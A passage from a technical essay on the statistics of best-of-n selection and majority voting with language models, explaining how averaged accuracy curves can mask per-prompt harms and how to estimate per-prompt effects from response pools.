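Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, studied voting with GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. In one test, on 500 fact-checking questions from the AVERITEC dataset, each with four possible verdicts, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes went from 2 to 1,000. They divided the questions into easy ones, where the correct answer is the model's most likely answer, and hard ones, where some wrong answer is more likely. The model answered one easy question correctly 67% of the time. It answered one hard question correctly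 34% of the time and gave a particular wrong answer 56% of the time. With enough votes, the system always gets the easy question right and the hard one wrong.

The definitions of easy and hard questions almost directly imply that accuracy rises on the easy ones and falls on the hard ones. The empirical finding is that a real benchmark had enough of both to change the shape of the average curve.

Chen and colleagues also worked out a simplified case with two possible answers per question. Suppose 60% of questions are easy, with a success rate of 0.85, and 40% are hard, with a success rate of 0.4. Average accuracy is then 0.670 with one vote, 0.704 with three, 0.711 with five and 0.709 with seven, and it eventually falls to 0.60. Going from one vote to three changes the success rate on a question by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The average therefore starts by rising if

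α p₁(1 − p₁)(2p₁ − 1) > (1 − α) p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂)

where α is now the share of easy questions and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on easy and hard ones. It later falls if p₁ + p₂ > 1, because the easy questions are then further from 50% than the hard ones, and voting settles them sooner. This is the same race between gains and losses as in the two-group example. (The published theorem has the condition on α the wrong way round, as these numbers confirm.)

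If the hard questions settle first, the average can fall and then rise. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern on high-school physics questions when a model filtered the answers before the vote, removing those it judged wrong.

Bay and Yearick explain that as n grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer to the problem. The success rate on that problem goes to 1 if this answer is right and to 0 otherwise. Average accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is right.

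On MATH-500, voting accuracy levelled off at 0.45 by about n = 64, while coverage kept rising to 0.88. Only 20% of the problems had a success rate above one half. More than half of the voting successes therefore came from problems the model usually got wrong. On these problems, the wrong answers were scattered enough that the correct one still got the most votes.

The difference of 0.43 between the two figures is roughly the share of problems on which the model found the correct answer at least once but the vote returned something else. With enough samples, voting lowers the success rate on each of these problems from a small positive number to zero. The loss on any one of them is less than 50 percentage points, because an answer with at least half the votes couldn't lose to a more common one. Average accuracy still rose from about 0.27 to 0.45, and you couldn't tell from that 18-point gain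 that voting lowers accuracy on roughly two problems in five.

### What carries over to reward-model selection

Coverage is the success rate of best-of-n with a perfect ranking, so the power law for coverage describes the best average curve any reward model could produce from the same responses. An imperfect reward model makes the exponent harder to interpret. As the previous section explained, with Gaussian scores the failure rate shrinks only as a power of n even on a single prompt. A power law in an average best-of-n curve could therefore come from a tail of very hard prompts or from ranking errors within each prompt, and probably comes from both.

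The figure of 0.45 applies only to voting. In best-of-n, a reward model can pick out a correct answer that appears once in 200 attempts, or a rare wrong one. If the success rate on each prompt eventually goes to 0 or 1, the best-of-n average also has a limit, which is the share of prompts on which correct responses have the stronger upper tail of scores. That share is 0.60 in the two-group example. At any practical n, the average may still be far from its limit.

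Bay and Yearick place real reward models somewhere between the voting ceiling and coverage. Coverage is a true upper bound, but a reward model can do worse than voting. In the two-group example, 90% of the responses to the second group's prompts are correct, so with enough samples voting would get all of those prompts right. If wrong answers to the first group's prompts are scattered enough that the correct answer is still the most common, voting's accuracy across both groups would approach 1.00, while best-of-n ends at 0.60.

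The example also shows that whether a prompt is easy depends on the method. Voting depends on how often the model gives each answer, while best-of-n depends on how the reward model scores the answers, so best-of-n can select a wrong answer even on a prompt that the model nearly always gets right. Brown and colleagues reported that both methods level off beyond several hundred samples, but the two plateaus may have different causes.

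### An older warning about learning curves

Psychologists ran into this problem decades earlier, in curves averaged over people. Experimenters plotted average performance against practice and read the curve as a description of how a person learns. The standard reference is William Estes's 1956 article, *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data*. According to the summary in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Estes warned that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)* (Glautier, 2013) credits both Murray Sidman and Estes with the underlying mathematical point that averaging the values of a function doesn't generally give the same result as applying the function to the average.

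Farrell and Lewandowsky's textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* uses 100 simulated learners to illustrate the problem. Each performs at chance for a while, then has an insight and improves along a nearly straight line. The learners improve at similar rates but start improving at very different times. Their average is a smooth curve that rises from the start and bends gradually, and it does not match any individual learner's curve. Rats learning to tell brightness levels apart produced almost the same pattern in 1953.

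Estes also worked out which functions keep their form when averaged. A function does so if each parameter either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the horizontal variable. The chapter gives quadratics as an example of functions that keep their form and exponentials as an example of functions that don't. Coverage, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, doesn't meet the condition because the parameter p is part of an expression raised to the power n.

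If every prompt followed the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, R(d) = αd − βd², with its own α and β, the average would follow it exactly, with the average α and the average β, because d depends only on n. Even so, the peak of the average could be far from the peak for any prompt. Suppose α = 1 for all prompts, β = 1/2 for half of them and β = 1/6 for the rest. The curves for the first half peak at about n = 6 and those for the second half at about n = 22,000, while the average peaks at about n = 25. A good fit to the average is also not evidence that the individual prompts follow the formula, since other mixtures of curves can produce something close to a parabola.

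The dispute over exponentials and power laws also began in psychology. For years, researchers thought that people's response times improved with practice according to a power law. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) describes the early support for this as an artifact of averaging over people who each improve in a way closer to exponential. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* (Murre and Chessa, 2011) proves that exponential curves average to an exact power function if their rates follow a gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers. This is the counterpart of the Beta case for coverage.

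They also compared three very different distributions of learning rates: one uniform, one exponential and one shaped like half of a bell curve. The three average curves soon became almost identical, close to 1/t after t rounds of practice, because the distributions have the same density at a rate of zero and the slowest learners determine the average once t is large. An experimenter can therefore use the shape of the average curve to learn about the slowest learners, or the hardest prompts, but can learn almost nothing from it about how the rest are distributed.

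Kornell and Bjork (2025) give the same warning about memory in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, arguing that a curve of average recall over time doesn't show how fast a person forgets any single memory.

### Reading an average that rises, plateaus or falls

For right-or-wrong tasks, a change in the average sets a minimum on how many prompts changed. Drawing 2n responses and keeping the highest-scoring one is equivalent to running best-of-n twice and keeping the winner with the higher score. Choosing between the two winners can't move any prompt's success rate by more than 25 percentage points. So if doubling n raises the average, dividing the rise by 25 points gives the smallest possible share of prompts that improved. If the average falls, the same calculation gives the smallest possible share that got worse.

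In the two-group example, the average rises from 0.54 to 0.63 between n = 1 and n = 2, so at least 36% of prompts must have improved (the true share is 60%). It falls by 0.065 between n = 8 and n = 16, so at least 26% must have got worse (the true share is 40%). These minimums apply to expected values. With real data, an experimenter would first have to rule out noise as the cause of the change.

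A rising average does not rule out large losses on some prompts. Between n = 1 and n = 8, the two-group average rises 20 points while the success rate on 40% of the prompts falls from 0.90 to 0.43.

The average curve may plateau because each prompt's success rate has settled, as with voting on MATH-500, because the reward model's scores carry no information, or because gains on some prompts cancel losses on others. For example, if half the prompts have a success rate of 1 − 0.7ⁿ and the other half 0.7ⁿ, the average is exactly 0.5 at every n. As n grows, the first group's success rate rises from 0.3 toward 1, while the second group's falls from 0.7 toward 0.

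A fall in the average curve shows that some prompts got worse over that range of n. It also shows that the reward model makes ranking errors on at least some prompts, because under a perfect ranking no prompt's success rate can fall. It doesn't show that any prompt's own curve has a peak.

Even a perfectly measured average can't settle that last point. Consider a second test in which all prompts are alike. On each one, 40% of the responses in the bottom 70% by reward-model score are correct, all of those between the 70th and 90th percentiles are correct, and 60% of the top 10% are correct. The winner comes from the bottom 70% only if all n responses do, which has probability 0.7ⁿ, and it comes from the bottom 90% with probability 0.9ⁿ. The success rate on every prompt is therefore

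0.4 × 0.7ⁿ + (0.9ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ) + 0.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) + 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ

The right-hand side equals the average curve of the two-group example at every n. In this second test, each prompt peaks at n = 6, and no other choice of n would do better than 0.74. In the first test, choosing n separately for each group would give 0.96. An experimenter has to look at results for individual prompts to find out which situation applies.

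## Estimating the effect of selection on each prompt

A per-prompt effect is the difference between two expected values, so an experimenter can't observe it directly and has to estimate it from a finite set of responses. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the language model, the reward model and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much the responses vary.
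2. Draw N responses to each prompt independently, with N much larger than the largest n of interest.
3. Score every response with the reward model and grade it for true quality. The scored and graded responses to one prompt form its *response pool*.
4. From each pool, calculate the expected quality of the best-of-n response for every n of interest.
5. Subtract the pool's mean quality, which estimates the baseline.

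Responses from separate sessions can go into one pool if the settings are the same. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions in which one model answered each MATH-500 problem 256 times. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than sampling noise.

### The pool estimator

An experimenter could do step 4 by simulation, repeatedly drawing n responses at random from the pool and averaging the winners' grades. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about a question-answering model that browses the web, gives an exact formula instead.

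Sort the pool by reward-model score, from lowest to highest. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n responses from the N in the pool. The i-th lowest response wins when the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 responses below it, which happens in C(i−1, n−1) of those choices. Its weight is therefore

wᵢ = C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

and the estimate of Qₙ is the sum of each response's weight times its grade. The estimate is unbiased, because any n responses from the pool are themselves a draw of n independent responses. The same pool also serves every n up to N, whereas simulating with fresh responses uses up n of them for each trial.

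With N = 5 and n = 2, there are ten possible pairs. The lowest-scoring response is selected from none of them, the next-lowest from one, and so on up to the highest, which is selected from four. The table applies these weights to two hypothetical prompts, with 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Lowest score | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest score | Best-of-2 | Pool mean | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
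| Weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | | | |
| Prompt A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Both pools contain three correct responses and differ only in how the responses are ordered. The average effect is zero, so a plot of average accuracy would be flat from n = 1 to n = 2.

Five responses are far too few to establish either effect. Even if the scores had nothing to do with correctness and each response was correct with probability 0.6, a pool of five would show an effect of at least 0.2 in one direction or the other 36% of the time.

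The baseline should come from the same pool as the best-of-n estimate. If a pool happens to contain unusually many correct responses, both the best-of-n estimate and the pool mean will tend to be too high, and subtracting the mean removes part of this error. In the example with uninformative scores, the standard deviation of the estimated effect is 0.15, but it would be 0.35 if the baseline came from a separate pool of five.

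Ties need care when the reward model gives whole-number scores. If d responses tie and c responses score below them, the tied group's average grade gets a weight of [C(c+d, n) − C(c, n)] / C(N, n). *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* notes that this is the same as breaking ties at random. If the second and third responses to prompt A had tied, its best-of-2 estimate would be 0.85. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, warn that plain sorting would instead favour responses according to their position in the file.

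A common alternative draws from the pool with replacement, so the same response can turn up twice. Its weights are (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ, as in the riddle example, where they were correct because the model had only four possible responses. When the pool is a sample from a much larger set of possible responses, these weights give a biased estimate. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same formula, when used to estimate the best result of n training runs, gives values that are too low on average. In one simulation with 25 runs, it ranked the worse of two neural networks higher for n between 20 and 25.

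The bias in per-prompt effects can go in either direction. At n = 2, drawing the same response twice amounts to no selection, so the formula shrinks every effect toward zero, multiplying it by (N − 1)/N. The effects for prompts A and B would be +0.16 and −0.16.

### How large the pool must be

The highest-scoring response in the pool has a weight of n/N. Its grade determines half of the estimate if n is half of N, and all of it if n equals N. The estimate is still unbiased, but in the second case it can only be 0 or 1 on a right-or-wrong task.

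The next table gives the standard error of an estimated effect at n = 16 for a prompt where half the responses are correct and the scores are unrelated to correctness.

| Pool size N | Weight of the highest-scoring response | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 0.48 |
| 32 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 64 | 25% | 0.18 |
| 256 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 1,600 | 1% | 0.03 |

For larger n, the standard error in this case is roughly √(n/(8N)). A standard error of 0.05 therefore requires a pool of about 50n responses, or 3,200 for best-of-64, and halving the error requires four times as many.

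If scores and correctness are related, the error can be larger or smaller. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, prove that for right-or-wrong grades the variance of the estimated success rate is never more than

n/(2eN) + (n/N)² + 1/N

where e is 2.718. With n = 16 and N = 1,600, this puts the standard error at no more than 0.05.

Published rules of thumb allow much smaller pools because they apply to averages over a whole benchmark. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes that a pool of two to four times n gives a stable enough estimate of coverage. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since independent errors on many prompts largely cancel. On a single prompt, however, the table shows that pools of that size leave a standard error of 0.18 to 0.28.

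*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) shows how well averaging across problems can work. The researchers first estimated coverage at n = 128 from pools of exactly 128 answers, so each problem counted as either solved or unsolved. To check this estimate, they drew 1,280 new answers per problem and got a coverage of 19.46%. Estimates from random sets of 128 answers varied around this value with a standard deviation of only 0.94 percentage points. But for a single problem with a true coverage of 0.5, a pool of 128 answers would give an estimate of 0 or 1, an error of 50 percentage points either way.

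The same applies to the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, whose largest n equalled the pool size of 8,192. At that n, each of the 128 prompts contributes the quality of a single response, so the individual values depend mostly on chance, though their mean may still be informative.

### Standard errors by resampling

Experimenters usually estimate the standard error for one prompt with the bootstrap. They draw N responses from the pool with replacement, keeping each response's score and grade together, and recalculate the effect. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and take the standard deviation of the recalculated effects as the estimate.

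The bootstrap works poorly when n is a large fraction of N, because resampling cannot produce a response that scores higher than the best one in the original pool. Suppose a model gives a wrong but very high-scoring response once in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-64 would select such a response 6% of the time. About 90% of 100-response pools would not contain one, so bootstrapping them would not reveal the problem. Most of the remaining pools would contain exactly one, and the bootstrap would select it 64% of the time, making the harm look about ten times as large as it is.

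Tang and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals from pools of 50 simulated training results. The intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but by n = 20 they did so only about 70% of the time.

Sarkar and Baichoo got better results when they bootstrapped answers within each question to draw a 95% band around an average best-of-n curve for n up to 64. The band missed the true curve at one or more values of n in 58 of 925 runs (6.3%), slightly more than the expected 46 or so. However, each curve was an average over at least 250 questions. The simulation by Tang and colleagues, which used one small pool and a fairly large n, is closer to estimating the effect on a single prompt.

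A more cautious method is to divide the pool into separate blocks and calculate the effect in each one. The pool must be large, because each block should still be several times larger than n. With ten blocks, the standard error of the mean effect is the standard deviation of the ten results divided by √10. Each block has its own highest-scoring responses, so this method captures at least some of the variation that the bootstrap misses.

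The right standard error for the average effect depends on which prompts the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of the responses, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If the conclusion concerns only the prompts tested, only prediction noise matters, and the experimenter resamples responses within each prompt. If it concerns all prompts of the same kind, data noise matters too, and the experimenter resamples whole prompts with their pools.

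Shah and Li give the standard error for the second case as the standard deviation of the per-prompt effects divided by the square root of the number of prompts. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with an average effect of +0.06, the effects have a standard deviation of 0.23, so the standard error is 0.023 even if every pool is large enough to make its own error negligible.

Counting individual responses as independent observations would make this error look far too small. Treating questions as independent can cause the same problem if the benchmark contains groups of related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for these groups.

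### Errors in the grades

So far the grades have counted as true, but many experiments use a language model or another reward model as the grader. Suppose it marks a share f of wrong responses as correct and a share g of correct responses as wrong, whatever their reward-model scores. The measured effect is then

(1 − f − g) × true effect

so random grading errors shrink effects towards zero without changing their sign. *OSReward* (2026), a study of models that judge whether computer-using agents completed their tasks, gives an idea of the size. Running the same judge twice on the same input changed 6–9% of verdicts. If those changes are random slips that affect right and wrong responses equally, they would turn an effect of 0.20 into about 0.18 or 0.19.

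Errors that the grader shares with the reward model are more serious. In the pool for prompt B, the highest-scoring response is wrong. If the grader mistakenly marked it correct, the best-of-2 estimate and the pool mean would both be 0.8, and the data would no longer show the harm from selection. Adding more graders may not help much, because the judges in *OSReward* tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the best three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone.

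*WebGPT* graded responses with a second reward model trained on separate data. This model's scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected it to overestimate quality for large enough n, because selection would eventually favour responses that exploit weaknesses common to both models.

An experimenter should not grade the winner with the same scores used to pick it. If two responses are equally good and their scores differ only by Gaussian noise, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard deviations of that noise above the true value. Selection then appears to help even though its true effect is zero.

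Shah and Li propose a method for cases where true quality is defined as a judge's average score and the judge's scores vary from run to run. For example, the judge might score every response three times. The experimenter picks winners by their average on the first two scores and grades them with the third, then rotates the roles of the three scores and averages the results. If the scores are independent, this gives an unbiased estimate for a system that selects on two scores. Shah and Li also prove that the same three scores can't, in general, give an unbiased estimate for a system that selects on all three. The method removes the effect of random noise in the scores, but it doesn't correct for a judge that consistently scores bad responses too high.

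### More prompts or more responses

Generating, scoring and grading responses costs money, so the experimenter has to choose between a few large pools and many small ones. Many small pools give a much better estimate of a benchmark's average accuracy.

Bay and Yearick explain this with the *intraclass correlation* ρ, which measures how similar responses to the same problem are in correctness compared with responses to different problems. If success rates vary between problems with variance Var(p) around an average s, then

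ρ = Var(p) / [s(1 − s)]

This measure is 0 if every problem has the same success rate, and 1 if the model always succeeds on some problems and always fails on the rest. It was estimated from the public *Large Language Monkeys* data.

| Benchmark | Model | Average success rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.93 | 0.41 |
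| MATH | Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| MATH | Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.48 | 0.61 |

For estimating average accuracy, N responses to one problem are worth only

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

responses that each go to a different problem. With ρ = 0.5, two responses are worth 1.33, ten are worth 1.82, and 10,000 are worth just under 2. Bay and Yearick therefore recommend about 1/ρ responses per problem, which here means about two, and spending the rest of the budget on more problems. They also point out that an experimenter who treated 256 responses per problem as independent would get a confidence interval about eleven times too narrow.

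Other studies reach similar conclusions. The derivation in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that, for a related average, one response per prompt gives the smallest variance when the only limit is the total number of responses. In an experiment on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to differences between questions. Asking each question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls for more questions and different prompt wordings.

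This advice applies when the benchmark represents a larger population of prompts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that if the target is the average over a fixed list, the variance due to the choice of prompts shrinks as the experiment covers more of the list. Once the experiment includes every prompt on the list, only more responses can reduce the error.

Two responses per prompt are also far too few to estimate per-prompt effects. They allow no calculation beyond n = 2, and adding more prompts doesn't help, because each prompt's effect has to be estimated from its own pool. The next table compares three designs for best-of-16, using the spread of true effects from the 100-prompt example and the noise within each pool from the earlier table of pool sizes.

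| Design | Total responses | Standard error, average effect | Standard error, one prompt's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 64 responses each | 6,400 | 0.030 | 0.18 |
| 100 prompts, 256 responses each | 25,600 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| 400 prompts, 64 responses each | 25,600 | 0.015 | 0.18 |

Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the error of the average and does nothing for any single prompt. Quadrupling the pool size halves the error for each prompt and barely improves the average. (Many noisy estimates can still reveal something about the distribution of effects, which the next section discusses.)

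### Variance between questions is not variance between effects

Sarkar and Baichoo measured how much of the variance lies between questions after selection. Write θ for the average of Qₙ(x) over all questions. If someone picks a question at random and runs best-of-n on it once, the variance of the result splits into two parts:

θ(1 − θ) = average of Qₙ(x)[1 − Qₙ(x)] + variance of Qₙ(x) across questions

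The first part comes from luck within a question, and the second from differences between questions.

They calculated this split for 185 score pools, each combining one set of answers with one reward model or other scorer. The answers came from two Llama 3.1 models on four benchmarks, with 100 answers per question. At n = 64, differences between questions accounted for a median of about three quarters of the variance.

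The limited number of stored answers probably makes this share larger. The researchers drew answers from each set of 100 with replacement, so the highest-scoring answer to a question was selected 47% of the time at n = 64. Repeatedly choosing from so few answers pushes each question's success rate towards 0 or 1. But many questions are close to those extremes even without selection. In a new experiment on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model's success rate was at least 98% or at most 2% on 58 of them.

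The three-quarters figure describes how much accuracy varies between questions, and it does not show that selection affects them differently. In the earlier 100-prompt example, where effects range from −0.2 to +0.5, 73% of the variance after selection lies between prompts. Suppose instead that selection raises the success rate from 0.04 to 0.10 on half the prompts and from 0.90 to 0.96 on the other half. The share between prompts is then 74%, even though every prompt gains exactly 0.06. The intraclass correlation has the same limitation because it also describes success rates. To measure how much the effects vary, an experimenter has to subtract each prompt's baseline first.

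The split does affect how many answers a reliable average curve requires. People often choose n by picking the best point on a plotted curve, so a trustworthy error band has to hold at every n at once. Sarkar and Baichoo compared the number of answers needed for three levels of assurance on the 100 MMLU-Pro questions, with n up to 64.

| Result | Answers generated |
|---|---|
| An unbiased estimate at every n, with no band | 6,400 |
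| A 95% band of ±3.1 points, with their method | 79,133 |
| The same band, with a standard fixed-size design | 192,000 |

Their method includes every question in each round, which removes the variance between questions, and makes two independent best-of-n draws per question. The squared difference between the two results averages twice the variance within that question, whatever its success rate. The method can therefore measure the remaining noise directly and stop early when it is low. Generating the answers cost $1.91, compared with $4.61 for the standard design.

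Even this band covers only the average. The 79,133 answers come to about 790 per question. With that many, the standard error of one question's effect at n = 64 would be about 0.10 if half the answers were correct and the scores carried no information. An experimenter could sample more answers for the questions whose results vary most, but would first have to find those questions. Sarkar and Baichoo calculated the best allocation for estimating the average, which would put 90% of the answers on 23 of the 100 questions. Finding this allocation with their method would require a preliminary sample of 179,200 answers, more than twice as many as the band itself requires.

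## Describing how the effects are distributed across prompts

The number of prompts with a negative estimated effect is usually higher than the number that selection actually harms. Suppose selection raises the success rate by 0.06 on each of 100 prompts, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10, which is about what a pool of 200 responses gives for best-of-16. About 27 of the 100 estimates will be negative, although selection harms no prompt. The estimates will run from roughly −0.19 to +0.31, and a histogram of them will look like evidence that selection helps some prompts a lot and hurts others.

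Counting changed answers is no better. Many evaluations compare one ordinary response with one selected response per prompt and count how many prompts go from right to wrong. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with an average effect of +0.06, selection lowers the success rate by 0.2 on 20 prompts. If the two responses are drawn separately, an average of 7.2 prompts would go from right to wrong. Comparing two ordinary responses instead would give a higher average, 8.0.

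*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study of how the presentation of a question changes a model's answers, repeats each prompt unchanged to measure this background rate, then subtracts it. In the example, this would give −0.8 and still miss the 20 harmed prompts, because one response per condition can't show how a prompt's success rate changed. The paper also warns that such rates need a stated denominator. The 7.2 changes are 7% of all prompts but 13% of those the model first got right.

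Several tools can correct for noise, and each answers a different question.

| Question | Tool |
|---|---|
| How much do the true effects vary? | Noise-corrected standard deviation |
| Do the scores carry any information on this prompt? | Shuffled scores |
| Does a finding hold up on fresh responses? | Second half of the pool |
| What is the best estimate for one prompt? | Shrinkage |
| What share of prompts does selection harm? | Deconvolution |
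| Which prompts does it harm? | False-discovery control |
| Are there effects of both signs at all? | Gail–Simon test |

### Subtracting the noise from the spread

Noise widens the histogram by a predictable amount. The variance of the estimates equals the variance of the true effects plus the average squared standard error, so

true standard deviation = √(observed standard deviation² − average squared standard error)

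If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.12 and a standard error of 0.10, the true effects have a standard deviation of √(0.0144 − 0.0100), or about 0.066. With 100 prompts, a 95% interval for this figure runs from about 0.02 to 0.09. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the data show no sign that the effects vary. If the standard errors are too small, as bootstrap standard errors can be when n is a large fraction of the pool, the corrected standard deviation will be too large.

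The correction matters more in some experiments than in others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in the answers typically contributes more variance than true differences between questions do. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) studied how often models comply with requests and found that most of the variance in per-item effects was real.

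The corrected spread doesn't determine how many prompts selection harms. Suppose the estimates above have a mean of 0.06. The true effects might follow a bell curve, or 55% of prompts might have no effect while the other 45% gain 0.133. Both distributions have that mean and a standard deviation of 0.066, but only the bell curve includes prompts that selection harms.

| | Below 0 | Below −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
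| Estimates, if the true effects follow a bell curve | 31% | 18% |
| Estimates, if 55% of prompts have no effect and 45% gain 0.133 | 32% | 18% |
| True effects, bell curve | 18% | 5% |
| True effects, 55% and 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest true share that this mean and standard deviation allow | 55% | 27% |

The estimates look almost the same in the two cases, but selection harms 18% of prompts in one and none in the other. The limit of 55% comes from moving the unaffected prompts slightly below zero, a change too small for any experiment to detect or any user to notice. An experimenter should therefore choose a *smallest effect of interest*, such as 0.05, before looking at the results, and count only the prompts whose effects exceed it in either direction.

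*Deconvolution* estimates the whole distribution of true effects by finding the one that best reproduces the observed histogram once noise of the known size is added. It works well when the noise is small compared with the features of interest. With 1,600 responses per prompt, the standard error would be about 0.03, and the groups at 0 and 0.133 would show up as separate peaks. At a standard error of 0.10, the estimate depends mostly on the shape the experimenter assumes for the distribution.

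### Shuffling the scores

The experimenter can check a single prompt by keeping its responses and grades, randomly shuffling the reward-model scores among them, and recalculating the effect. Shuffled scores contain no information about correctness, so any remaining effect is due to chance. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times shows how large an effect chance can produce with those responses.

Prompt A in the previous section had a pool of five responses, three of them correct, and an estimated best-of-2 effect of +0.2. Three correct and two wrong responses can be ordered by score in ten ways. Two of the ten give an effect of +0.2 or more, so prompt A's result is unremarkable, as is prompt B's effect of −0.2.

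The effect averages exactly zero over all possible shuffles, because selecting on shuffled scores is the same as picking a response at random. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) calculates the average quality of a random pick directly, using the mean quality of all eight candidates as the baseline in its best-of-8 test.

A baseline chosen with hindsight is harder to interpret. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) compared best-of-32 with a rule that always returns the response in the same position, such as the 17th drawn. The comparison used whichever position scored best, although position has no bearing on quality. Reward models did worse than this rule in 30 of 70 tests. With about 500 questions per test, the luckiest of 32 positions would beat an average one by up to about 5 percentage points, so many of those reward models may still have been better than picking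 a response at random.

Shuffling each prompt's scores produces a second histogram to compare with the real one. If the real histogram is no wider, there is little evidence that effects differ between prompts. This control can't detect errors that the grader shares with the reward model. It is also uninformative when the responses in a pool are all correct or all wrong, because every shuffle then gives an effect of zero.

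### Checking on the second half of the pool

Another method splits each pool at random into two halves and estimates the effect in each. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the covariance of the two estimates across prompts is an estimate of the variance of the true effects. This method requires no standard errors, so it is a useful check on the subtraction above. Each half should be several times larger than n.

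The split also corrects for selecting prompts that were merely unlucky. Suppose the true effects follow the bell curve with mean 0.06 and standard deviation 0.066. In a half-pool the standard error is 0.14, and the ten lowest of 100 estimates average about −0.21. In the other half, the same ten prompts average about +0.01. An experimenter who reported the first figure would be reporting a large loss that is mostly due to chance.

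A list selected on one set of samples may perform well on average on new samples, even if many of its items would not be selected again. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies language models from their one-word answers, chose the most informative questions on half the samples and tested them on the other half. Ten chosen questions beat ten random ones by 14 percentage points, but the lists from the two halves shared only four questions. The same could be true of a list of the most harmed prompts.

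### Shrinking individual estimates

The best guess for a single prompt lies between its own estimate and the average over all prompts. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025), a paper on online experiments, gives the standard formula:

shrunken effect = (1 − B) × average effect + B × estimated effect

B = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error)

In the running example, B is 0.0044/0.0144, or 0.31. A prompt with an estimated effect of −0.15 gets a shrunken effect of −0.004. If the bell curve is right, the probability that selection harms this prompt is about 53%, so its large estimated loss is only weak evidence of harm.

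Shrunken effects are good estimates for individual prompts, but a histogram of them is misleading because they vary less than the true effects do. In this example, 18% of the true effects are negative, compared with 31% of the raw estimates and 5% of the shrunken ones. Averaging each prompt's probability of harm gives a better estimate of the share of prompts that selection harms, and it gives the correct 18% if the statistical model is right.

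The formula assumes that all the effects come from one common distribution, and *Learning Across Experiments and Time* warns that this assumption often fails in practice. It's doubtful for prompts too. A prompt that the model always gets right has an effect of exactly zero, so pulling it towards +0.06 makes no sense. Coding and mathematics prompts may also have different average effects, in which case each prompt's effect should shrink towards the average for its own kind.

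### Naming harmed prompts

Naming particular prompts as harmed requires stronger evidence than estimating how many there are. If 100 prompts have no effect and the experimenter tests each at the 5% level, about five will look harmed. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false names on the list:

1. For each of m prompts, calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that selection does it no harm.
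2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, where q is the tolerated share of false names, such as 10%.
4. Name the first k prompts.

In the 100-prompt example, 60 prompts have a success rate of exactly 0 or 1, and their pools always give an effect of zero. That leaves 40 prompts to test, and selection harms 20 of them. With q = 10% and the standard errors given earlier for best-of-16, the procedure would detect about 2 of the 20 harmed prompts from pools of 64 responses, about 13 from pools of 256, and all 20 from pools of 1,600.

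In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) combined this correction with a split sample. They used a public dataset of five benchmarks with 32 responses per prompt. For each of 70 combinations of benchmark and scorer, they used half the data to look for signs that the top-ranked responses were worse than average, and set a lower n where they found them. They then used the other half to test whether the lower n helped. Failures were rare and all in code generation. But the curves average over the prompts in each combination, so a combination with no detected failure may still include prompts on which best-of-n does harm.

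### A test for effects of opposite sign

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment seems to help some groups of patients and harm others. In *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets* (1985), Gail and Simon distinguish effects that vary only in size from effects that also change direction. They call the second kind a qualitative or crossover interaction, and think it usually matters more clinically.

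Their test divides each group's estimated effect by its standard error and squares the result. It adds up these squares separately for the groups with positive and negative estimates, and takes the smaller total as the test statistic Q. With g groups, the p-value is

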